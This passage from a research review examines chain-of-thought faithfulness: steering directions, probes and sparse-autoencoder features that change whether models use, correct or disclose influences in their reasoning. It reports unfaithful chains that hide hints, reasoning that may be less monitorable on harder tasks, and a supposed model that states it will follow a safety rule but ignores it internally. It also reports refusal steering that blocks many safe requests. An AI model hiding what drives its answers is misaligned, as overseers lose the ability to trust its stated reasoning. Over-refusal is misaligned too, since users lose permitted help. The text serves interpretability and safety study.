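Steering with v had a large effect on how often the models answered correctly despite an inserted mistake. Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the altered GSM8K problems correctly without steering, nearly 90% when the researchers added v, and slightly over 50% when they subtracted it. The other models changed in the same directions. The effect was smaller when the researchers asked the models to find the wrong step in someone else's solution. On one set of such problems, Qwen3-4B located 56% of the mistakes with v added and 52% without it. Adding v also made it slightly more likely to find fault with correct solutions.

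These results are good evidence that one direction can make a model recover from more inserted mistakes. They don't establish that it makes the chain of thought more faithful, because accuracy counts both open and silent repairs. Suppose the extra 13 points for Qwen3-4B are all cases in which it used to follow the mistake, so the text already accounted for the answer. If the new repairs are open, the share of cases in which the text accounts for the answer stays the same. If they are silent, that share falls by 13 points. The share could also rise if steering makes the model mention corrections it used to make silently. The promoted words make this plausible, but confirming it would require classifying the steered text.

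On problems without an inserted mistake, the same steering mostly changed accuracy by a few points or less. Qwen3-4B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 57.7% to 62.9%. This gain is hard to interpret because the unsteered model had answered 96% of GSM8K problems correctly earlier in the study.

### Mistakes that the model makes itself

Detecting its own mistakes may not help a model, because they are often on problems it can't solve, whereas inserted mistakes usually appear in problems it could have solved. In the study by Phan and colleagues, when a model's thinking went wrong on GSM8K without interference, its response was right only about 5% to 11% of the time.

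In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to detect and correct such mistakes. They trained probes to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new maths problems. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

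A probe on the first step alone had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words in that step. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model conceals what it has detected. But the classifier uses word frequencies and can't check whether 4 × 12 is 46, so a careful reader of the same text might do much better.

They then tried to reduce errors by removing the probe's direction from the activations:

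h' = h − α (h · w) w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component along w, and a larger value reverses it. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, but fell to 47% at the strongest setting. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64%.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced activations from a wrong solution with activations from a right solution to the same problem. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal mixture of the two sets of activations lowered it to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal a mistake but can't be used to correct it.

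The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the study's, which is that there is no sign of a strong effect from steering, but a modest one can't be ruled out. Two solutions to the same problem can differ in wording and order, so mixing their activations is likely to disrupt the model whether or not the error signal affects its reasoning. In the same test, subtracting the error direction alone raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of only 15 problems, in which case the model got two more right.

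The contrast with the critique vector has several possible causes. Yuan and colleagues mostly tested ordinary models, while Phan and colleagues tested reasoning models. A probe's weights pick out whatever best separates right from wrong solutions, which may not be what the network uses to correct itself. But the kind of mistake probably matters most. When Yuan and colleagues had the models retry only the problems they had got wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Making the models better at detecting errors is unlikely to help much more, because the retries already targeted exactly the wrong answers.

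Simple arithmetic errors are easier to correct. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on sums of three-digit numbers. The probes could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right, and they also worked on GSM8K problems that need only addition. Sun and colleagues used the probes to choose which steps the model should redo, rather than to steer it. This raised the model's accuracy and changed few of the steps that were already right.

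## Directions that change how far the answer depends on the reasoning

A model can correct a mistake in its chain of thought and still give the uncorrected answer. For example, the chain for the pen problem might read "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 9 = 37. Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so 39 are left." and the model might then answer 37. Some researchers have looked for directions that change whether a model uses a step it has written, and others for directions that change whether it mentions a hint.

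### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score every sentence in a chain of thought by its effect on the answer. Altering one sentence and leaving the rest alone isn't enough, they argue, because a sentence may support a conclusion that the earlier steps already reach. They therefore alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with wrong numbers in the earlier steps as well. Each time, they make the model answer immediately after the step and record the probability of its original final answer, y*:

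score = ½ × ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Here s is the step, C is everything before it, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. The researchers alter a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3, or by deleting the step if it contains no numbers.

Suppose the chain for the pen problem ends with the check "12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39." After correct sums, the model might give 39 a probability of 0.98 with this check and 0.97 with an altered one. After wrong sums, the probabilities might be 0.70 and 0.10. The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.60), or about 0.31. If we altered only the check and left the sums correct, the difference would be 0.01 and the check would seem useless.

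Zhao and colleagues applied this to three small reasoning models: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both trained on R1's output, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron. On AIME problems, the Qwen model's steps averaged a score of about 0.03, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. About 12% of the Qwen model's self-checks and 21% of Nemotron's scored below 0.005. They conclude that most written steps are "decorative", meaning they look like reasoning but hardly affect the answer.

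The scoring method probably exaggerates this. The model has to answer straight after each step, and early in a long solution it may be unable to reach the final answer whether the step is right or wrong. The step may then score near zero even if everything later depends on it. This could explain why later steps scored higher on average, while Jia and Mu, who let the model continue, found that early mistakes did more damage. It could also explain why the researchers found just as many low scores on hard problems as on easier ones.

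The 2.3% figure can also miss steps that are essential but useless without the steps before them. Such a step can have a first difference of 1 and a second difference of 0, which gives a score of only 0.5. To score above 0.7, a step must have a large effect in both conditions. The 6.4% figure is therefore a better guide to how many steps matter, though it is probably still too low.

### Making a model use or disregard a step

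Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction that changes how much a model uses a reasoning step. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored 0. Both groups came from AMC, a set of school competition problems. The direction should work whatever the step says, unlike an answer direction, which pushes a model towards "yes" or "no".

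The researchers tested the direction on reasoning steps into which they had inserted wrong numbers. The first test used cases where the model had ignored the mistake and answered correctly. They added the direction to every token of the mistaken step, at one layer, and counted how often the answer became wrong. The second test used cases where the mistake had led the model to a wrong answer. They subtracted the direction and counted how often the right answer came back. The table compares the results with those from random directions of the same length, using the best layer for each.

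| Model and questions | Answer becomes wrong: random | Answer becomes wrong: direction added | Answer becomes right: random | Answer becomes right: direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, AMC | 4.0% | 55.0% | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME | 1.5% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 8B, AMC | 3.5% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
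| Llama 8B, AIME | 2.5% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AMC | 4.5% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME | 6.5% | 39.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |

The direction outperformed random ones in every case, including on the two question sets not used to find it. The advantage is clearest for Qwen. For Llama on MATH, the second-test percentages are consistent with a sample of 48 problems. If so, subtracting the direction fixed 26 answers, compared with 23 for a random direction.

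The first test counts any wrong answer, so its large effects are hard to interpret. If adding the direction to "4 × 12 = 46" changes the answer from 39 to 37, the model has probably followed the mistake. If the answer changes to 52, steering may just have disrupted the arithmetic. The low figures for random directions make general disruption less likely, but a direction taken from real activations can disturb a model more than a random one. Counting how many of the new answers follow from the mistake would separate these cases from other wrong answers.

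A third test avoids this difficulty, because success means getting the right answer. The researchers collected cases like the one at the start of this section, where the model had written a correct self-check but still answered wrongly because earlier steps had been altered. Adding the direction to the self-check restored the right answer in at most about 51% of cases. This suggests the model could use these checks but normally didn't.

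Steering may work partly by changing attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing a later one. Adding the direction increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. But directly multiplying the attention to a step had much weaker effects in most versions of the first test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model first computes whether to use a step and only then adjusts its attention.

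The direction that Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe controls how strongly a reasoning step influences the answer, whether or not the step is correct. Applying it to a mistake makes the model less accurate, while applying it to a valid correction makes the model more accurate. In a summary of the work, they raise the possibility that a model could write that it will follow a safety rule and then disregard that sentence internally, but they have not shown a model doing this.

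### An earlier attempt

These effects are much larger than we would expect from an earlier study. In *On the Difficulty of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Ley and colleagues (2024) tried to improve faithfulness by putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and editing activations. They report "minimal success" with activation editing. The other two methods brought marginal gains that didn't carry over to different reasoning and question-answering benchmarks.

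The difference may partly come from how researchers decide which examples are faithful. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2024 study measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed when a step was added. As another comparison, they built a direction from steps chosen in a similar way. Adding it to ignored mistakes changed only 1.5% to 11% of answers, while adding their own direction changed 14% to 59.5%. A measure that misses redundant but useful steps will put some of them in the unfaithful group, which blurs the difference between the two groups' averages.

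The two studies also had different goals. Tanneru and colleagues aimed to make chains of thought more faithful in general, while Zhao and colleagues changed the influence of one step at a time, in problems they had selected because the answer could change in the direction they were testing. The success of the second study therefore doesn't overturn the result of the first. Steering a whole chain would also strengthen the influence of any mistakes in it, so it isn't obvious that the same direction would make whole chains more useful.

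### A model trained to write idle reasoning

*Analysing CoT alignment in thinking LLMs with low-dimensional steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model deliberately trained to write useless reasoning. The author fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained on R1's output, on school maths problems. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, in which remarks that made little or no progress came before a correct, well-argued answer. The fine-tuned model kept nearly all of its accuracy, so it didn't need the chain of thought for most of these problems.

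The author then compared the average activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Subtracting the difference at the start of the reasoning made the chain of thought coherent again, and subtracting enough of it removed every trace of the fine-tuning. Adding more of the difference changed little, except perhaps to make the chain longer. This is an impressive demonstration of control, but it doesn't require a general feature for coherent reasoning. The difference contains whatever the fine-tuning changed at that point, so subtracting it should undo much of the change.

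A second direction, taken from the tokens just after the reasoning, had the opposite effect to what the author expected. Subtracting it made the answer less helpful and more like the idle chain of thought. Adding it produced more of an attempt to answer the question, but not a coherent answer. The author hypothesizes that subtracting this direction makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning, so the answer is useless when the reasoning is.

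Subtracting the difference may instead have removed the model's ability, learned in fine-tuning, to give a good answer after a page of idle remarks. The model would then continue in the style of the preceding text, with no change in how much it relies on its reasoning. To test between the two explanations, the author could give the model a coherent chain containing "4 × 12 = 46". If the author's explanation is right, subtracting the direction should make the answer 37 more common.

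Both directions had little or no effect on the original model, which the author takes as a sign that steering works best on behaviour a model already has. The steered outputs were sometimes ungrammatical or stuck on one token. Random directions and directions from other layers did much less, so the effects don't come just from disturbing the model. The project took a couple of days, and the author presents it as exploratory.

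### Making a model mention the hint

A separate line of work studies directions for disclosure. In the ICLR workshop paper *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found that directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models partly separate faithful from unfaithful cases. Steering "recovered" up to 46% of the unfaithful cases, with collateral effects below 5%. Directions built from synthetic text worked about as well as those built from the models' own chains.

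In a follow-up study, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) test how widely such steering works. They note that the recovery rate covers only chains that were unfaithful before steering. Chains that steering makes unfaithful are counted separately, as collateral effects.

This distinction matters because steering can change which chains mention the hint without adding many mentions overall. In the follow-up study, steering Gemma-3 12B on GPQA questions made about 21% of chains start mentioning the hint and about 14% stop, a net gain of only seven points. Yet the chains that started mentioning it were about 40% of those that hadn't before, a recovery rate almost as high as the 46%. The low collateral figure suggests that Occhipinti and colleagues achieved a cleaner effect.

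Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong options. GPT-5-nano judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for chains that mentioned the hint and those that didn't, then added it at one layer to every token the model generated. The table shows each rate before and after steering. The GPQA rows combine all four hints, while the MMLU row covers only the professor's opinion. The disclosure rate here covers every answer that matches the hint, including those the model might have chosen without it.

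| Model and questions | Answer matches the hint | Chain mentions the hint | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA | 63% → 64% | 52% → 51% | 61% → 60% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA | 41% → 41% | 47% → 48% | 54% → 59% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 52% → 58% |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 69% → 95% |

Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in the largest model, and mostly on MMLU. There the rate of mentions rose by 26 points, while the model followed the hint about as often as before. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that steering makes the model report the hint without making it rely on the hint more.

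On MMLU, the share of chains mentioning the professor's hint also rose among answers that didn't match it, from about 59% to about 86%. So the direction seems to make the model mention the hint whether or not the hint affected the answer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some of the new mentions may describe a factor that played no part in the computation.

A direction built from one type of hint or one question set worked about as well on the others. The size of the effect depended on the questions used for steering rather than those used to build the direction. A direction optimised to make the model say it would consider the hints in the problem, without naming any particular hint, worked about as well as the others.

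This could mean that all the directions capture the same general tendency to disclose. It could also mean that, for some models and questions, steering along any direction easily produces a mention of the hint. Nguyen and colleagues built directions in four ways, but none was random, so their results don't rule out the second explanation.

### What an average can hide

Almost any two groups of texts have different average activations, so researchers can always compute a direction between them. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations well, that direction is approximately a sum over features:

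v ≈ Σ (a_j − b_j) w_j

Here a_j and b_j are the average values of feature j in the two groups, and w_j is the feature's direction. In the two-dimensional toy example, suppose doubt averages 0.5 and arithmetic 2.0 in steps the model uses, while in unused steps they average 1.5 and 1.0. The direction from unused to used steps is (−1, 1), which lowers doubt and raises arithmetic. If adding it makes the model use more of its steps, we can't tell which change was responsible or whether both were needed.

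The direction Zhao and colleagues found could easily be a mixture of this kind. Their method gives higher scores to steps that settle the answer at once, so many of the highest-scoring steps may just state a result. The direction might then mark a number as the result. Adding it to "4 × 12 = 46" would draw attention to the 46 without making the model work through the step more carefully. But directions from higher-scoring steps steered Nemotron more strongly, which suggests that the score tracks something real inside the model.

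A sparse feature would be stronger evidence for a single component because researchers could amplify or ablate it alone. If ablating it stopped the model from using its written steps, and ablating equally active random features did not, that would be fairly good evidence for a single faithfulness feature. Finding a sparse feature isn't proof by itself. Singhal and Kumar found two that were active only in their hint-hiding model, but they didn't show that either one caused the model to hide hints.

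A direction can also summarise the data well and still be a poor control. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies a different kind of faithfulness, whether a model sticks to a document the user supplies. The researchers compared activations for 82 pairs of documents and found that one direction explained 75.6% of the variation in the differences. Steering with a closely related direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%. The effect collapsed at about twice the best steering strength, and the researchers warn against treating the direction as "a clean control knob".

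The evidence on disclosure doesn't clearly show one shared direction either. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions for three of the four hints were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. But a direction built from BIG-Bench Hard questions worked on other question sets even though it didn't resemble the directions built from those sets. It came from an earlier layer, where the same information may take a different form, so the lack of resemblance isn't strong evidence against a shared feature.

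The probes also did not help predict where steering would work. Across the four hints on GPQA, the accuracy of the probes for whether the model mentions a hint was unrelated to the effect of steering.

### Whether dependence and disclosure move together

None of these experiments shows one direction changing both how much the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning discloses a hint. Zhao and colleagues changed how much the answer depends on the reasoning, but they planted no hints. Nguyen and colleagues changed whether the reasoning discloses a hint and checked how often the model followed the hint, but they didn't insert mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer followed the text.

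The LessWrong author tried both, but in separate models with separate directions. In the disclosure experiment, the author gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model hints such as an expert's opinion and built a direction from about 50 examples of each kind. With strong steering towards disclosure, every answer was either correct or came with an early mention of the hint. Steering the other way delayed the mentions and produced more wrong answers with no mention of the hint. The examples were few and similar to one another, and the author did not test whether the answers also depended more on the written reasoning.

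Researchers could combine the two kinds of test fairly easily. They could add the direction for using a step to a chain written under the influence of a hint and count how often the rest of the chain mentions the hint. They could also add the disclosure direction after inserting "4 × 12 = 46" and sort the results into following, silent repair, open repair and other wrong answers.

Results without steering suggest that an answer can depend on the chain of thought even when the chain leaves out something that influenced the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's results, for example, chains passed on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a reason for such omissions. Statements in a chain usually serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not help the model reach an answer.

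On harder questions, answers may depend more on the reasoning even as the reasoning becomes less monitorable. Jia and Mu found that models followed inserted mistakes more often on harder questions, so their answers depended more on the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reports consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. It also reports that more monitorable models paid more attention to the prompt while reasoning and answering, but often less attention to the reasoning while answering. Attention is a rough proxy for dependence, since a model can attend to a step without using it. But if the pattern holds, training that makes reasoning easier to monitor could also make the answer less dependent on it.

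## Side effects and rival explanations of feature steering

Suppose a researcher strengthens a feature and the model more often writes "wait, 4 × 12 is 48" and answers 39. The chain of thought may describe more accurately how the model reaches its answer. But steering could produce similar results in at least four less interesting ways.

| Rival explanation | What steering may have done | Control |
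|---|---|---|
| General damage | Disturbed the model, so that answers change for no particular reason | Random features or directions of equal size, and unrelated tasks |
| Compliance | Made the model accept any text in its context | Unrelated tasks with misleading text outside the chain of thought |
| Trigger words | Made words such as "wait" more likely | Paraphrases without those words, and the word alone without steering |
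| Length | Made the model write more | Unsteered chains of the same length |

Steering can raise a faithfulness score by damaging the model's general abilities. If steering makes a model worse at arithmetic, the model will change more of its answers after an inserted mistake and so score higher on the original mistake-insertion test.

Steering that makes a model more compliant can have the same effect, because the model will follow "4 × 12 = 46" more often. To check for this, a researcher could put the wrong equation in a user's message instead of the model's reasoning, or state that the capital of France is Tokyo. If steering makes the model accept these claims too, it hasn't specifically strengthened the link between the model's own reasoning and its answer.

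Phan and colleagues made silent repairs much rarer by adding the word "Wait" to the model's thinking, without any steering. A feature that only makes the model more likely to write that word could therefore look like a feature for honest correction.

### Steering compared with prompting

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the general damage caused by Auto Steer, a tool made by Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as being funny, in plain language. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for several of those features.

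The researchers tested 14 target behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, and asked for a chain of thought each time. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for coherence and for how well they showed the target behaviour, each on a scale up to 5.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no intervention | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
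| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B, no intervention | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower in the small model and 13 points lower in the large one. The small model's accuracy was 32.2% when steered to be funny and 24.7% when steered to be educational, and the latter is about what guessing among four options would give.

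Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. Their results support this, but the prompt was harmless partly because it did so little, raising the large model's behaviour score by only 0.02. The researchers tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so a weaker edit, or an edit to one feature, might do less harm. They also counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so some of the measured drop in accuracy may come from formatting errors.

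### The cost of a refusal feature

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes steering one feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. To find it, the researchers recorded which features were active when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped these candidates one at a time and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table compares clamping that feature to 10 or 12 with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests.

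| | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower accuracy. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain it either, because the researchers added the missing part of each activation back in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. To distinguish such entanglement from the harm that any strong clamp would do, researchers need to clamp unrelated features just as strongly and compare the damage.

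### Random directions of equal size

Two vectors of the same length can change an activation's length and direction by different amounts, depending on where they point. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, therefore matched their random directions to the real features so that both lengthened the activations by the same factor and turned them by the same angle.

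Researchers turned down three features linked to philosophical language in Qwen3-1.7B, then asked the model for ordinary things, such as a soup recipe. In 7 of 72 responses, the model wrote sentences with placeholders instead of content. With random directions of equal size, it did this in only 6 of 2,400. A direction that outperforms random ones on a faithfulness test may therefore do so partly because it damages the model's output, so researchers also need to test it on unrelated tasks.

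Steering can cause damage that the usual checks miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings that passed automatic checks for repetition and length even though the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of its normal level. The random directions also reduced that variety, by about a third.

### Single features, averages and decaying strength

Steering with an average difference between activations can work better than steering with a single sparse feature. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the two methods on Gemma 2 models. One task was to get answers in JSON, a structured data format, without an instruction to use it. The average difference succeeded in 97.6% of cases and the best single feature in 43.9%. For answers entirely in lower case, the rates were 95.6% and 92.2%, compared with 80% for an explicit instruction.

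The JSON test also included a control for trigger words. When Xie steered with the average difference, every response began with "fastjson". When Xie added that word to the prompt instead of steering, the model did worse, so the direction's effect did not come from that word alone.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, steering with the average difference between raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the average difference between sparse features. They caution that the two methods steered different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the cause of the gap.

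Constant steering with a single feature often made Gemma repeat one word, such as "Since". Xie's remedy is to let the strength decay as the model writes:

strength at token t = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here α is the starting strength, t counts tokens from zero, and ω and k set how fast the strength falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second, 22 at the third and less than 1 by the ninth. Xie also rescales each steered activation to its original length. He reports that steering with a single feature, with decay, worked better on maths word problems than steering with the average difference.

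Decay limits the damage, but it makes the trigger-word explanation harder to rule out, because nearly all the steering now happens while the model writes its first few words. Xie himself compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt. The effect also resembles that of a feature He, Xiong and colleagues found, which started a chain of thought by making "Let" the most likely first word. To change how a model handles an inserted mistake, a researcher would have to begin the decay at the mistake.

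### Whether reasoning features respond to words

Reasoning text is full of words such as "wait", so a feature that responds only to the word can pass for one that represents backtracking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests for this in six open models. For each combination of model, layer and set of reasoning texts, the researchers took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured the change:

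d = (average activity with the words − average activity without them) / standard deviation

They counted a feature as responding to words if the effect size d was at least 0.2 and statistically significant with at least one of several ways of inserting the words. Between 45% and 90% of the features qualified, depending on the combination. But this standard is lenient. In the main results, only 23% to 66% reached a d of 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect.

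The researchers next examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what each feature detected, write ordinary text to activate it, and paraphrase reasoning text to silence it. The ordinary text had to raise the feature to at least half of its highest activity on the original reasoning samples, and the paraphrase had to bring it below 5% of that peak. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

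This is good evidence against calling any of these features a pure representation of reasoning. But the test is very demanding. Gemini saw which words activated each feature and had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions, so a feature that usually tracks doubt could still fail. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning, such as those for French text, would show how many of them pass. The researchers accept that a feature might respond to both a word and the reasoning around it, or that reasoning might be spread over many features.

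They also give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to words. Suppose the activations for backtracking contain a fixed component of size 2 for the word "wait", plus a varied remainder of total size 1 spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. In an idealised autoencoder, the sparsity penalty shrinks every feature value by a fixed amount and sets smaller values to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the component for "wait" keeps 1.8 of its 2, but the remainder keeps only about 1% of its energy (the sum of its squared values).

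Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism in *Beyond Token Scale* but try to fix the autoencoder. They point out that "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word "wait" without any backtracking, while a person can describe turning back from a blocked route without using the word. They averaged activations from Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an autoencoder on the averages instead of on single tokens.

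They then rewrote passages to keep the backtracking but remove its usual words. The backtracking feature from the new autoencoder detected 66% of these passages, while the features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking beyond the usual words, and a single feature can capture much of it. This doesn't show that the feature can control backtracking. Wang and colleagues also steered with 1,000 of the new features and found that these features moved text towards their labelled concepts more effectively, but they didn't test whether the model then corrected more mistakes.

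A feature that doesn't represent reasoning could also start useful reasoning merely by promoting a trigger word. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B. When the researchers started the model's answers with different words, the openings that gave the best maths accuracy also made the later activations more like those for reasoning text.

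### Labels are hypotheses

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes one feature as a sign of exploratory reasoning and self-correction, based on the texts that activate it. This kind of label predicts where a feature will be active but doesn't establish what turning the feature up will do.

In Xie's results, some features' labels did not match the effects of steering with them. One feature had a label about JSON, but steering with it never produced valid JSON. Steering with two others made the model write in lower case more than 90% of the time, although their labels were about things such as audio and punctuation.

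The effect of steering can also change with its strength, which a test at a single strength would miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature labeled as the disclaimer that one is an AI. Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B included such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they turned the feature up, the disclaimers gave way to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though many of these answers were only partly coherent. When they turned it up further, the disclaimers disappeared altogether.

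Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing a feature's label on new texts, including near misses. A feature labelled "doubt about a calculation" should be active on "that can't be right, four twelves are 48" and inactive on "I doubt it will rain". A label that passes may still describe a feature that doesn't affect the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that 9% of the features that matched a known concept had no causal effect in an excellent autoencoder, and up to 77% had none in a poor one.

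### One concept in several features

An autoencoder may split doubt into separate features for doubt about sums, facts and the wording of the question, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some contexts. For example, a feature for the word "wait" might also represent the doubt that usually comes with it, so the general doubt feature could stay at zero in those sentences even though the model still represents doubt.

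Feature splitting also complicates ablation. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down any one of their three philosophical features alone, the model still wrote normal recipes. The placeholders appeared only when they turned down all three, so testing one feature at a time would have made all three seem irrelevant. Part of the difference may be that turning down three features at the same setting changes the activations more than turning down one.

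A changed answer can also mislead, because an edit can control the answer without revealing how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, from work by Makelov and colleagues, in which activation patching changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. Similarly, someone could find a feature that makes a model follow its written steps even if the model normally relies on a different mechanism.

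### Variation between models

Most of these experiments use a few models, and steering methods often fail to carry over to others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three uses sparse-autoencoder features:

- DoLa compares the word predictions at a model's last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words that have become more likely in between.
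- Function vectors add the average output of selected parts of the attention mechanism.
- Task vectors replace an activation with one from a prompt that contains worked examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models and tuned its settings for each. On the main score for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, DoLa helped two models, made no difference to five and hurt three. Llama 7B rose from 26% to 32%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Part of the benefit in the original DoLa study came from how the scores were calculated. That study reported a rise from 41% to 64% for Llama 7B on another TruthfulQA measure, but Da Silva and colleagues got 52% after correcting the calculation. Function vectors and task vectors also worked well in some models and poorly in others.

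The result of steering a sparse feature can depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines 3.9 million features from six models and counts those that respond to only one word and its variants. For models of similar size, such features were 46 times as common in one family of autoencoders as in another, and model size made less difference within a family. A researcher who finds a feature that seems to tune faithfulness should therefore look for it in a second autoencoder trained on the same model before trying other models.
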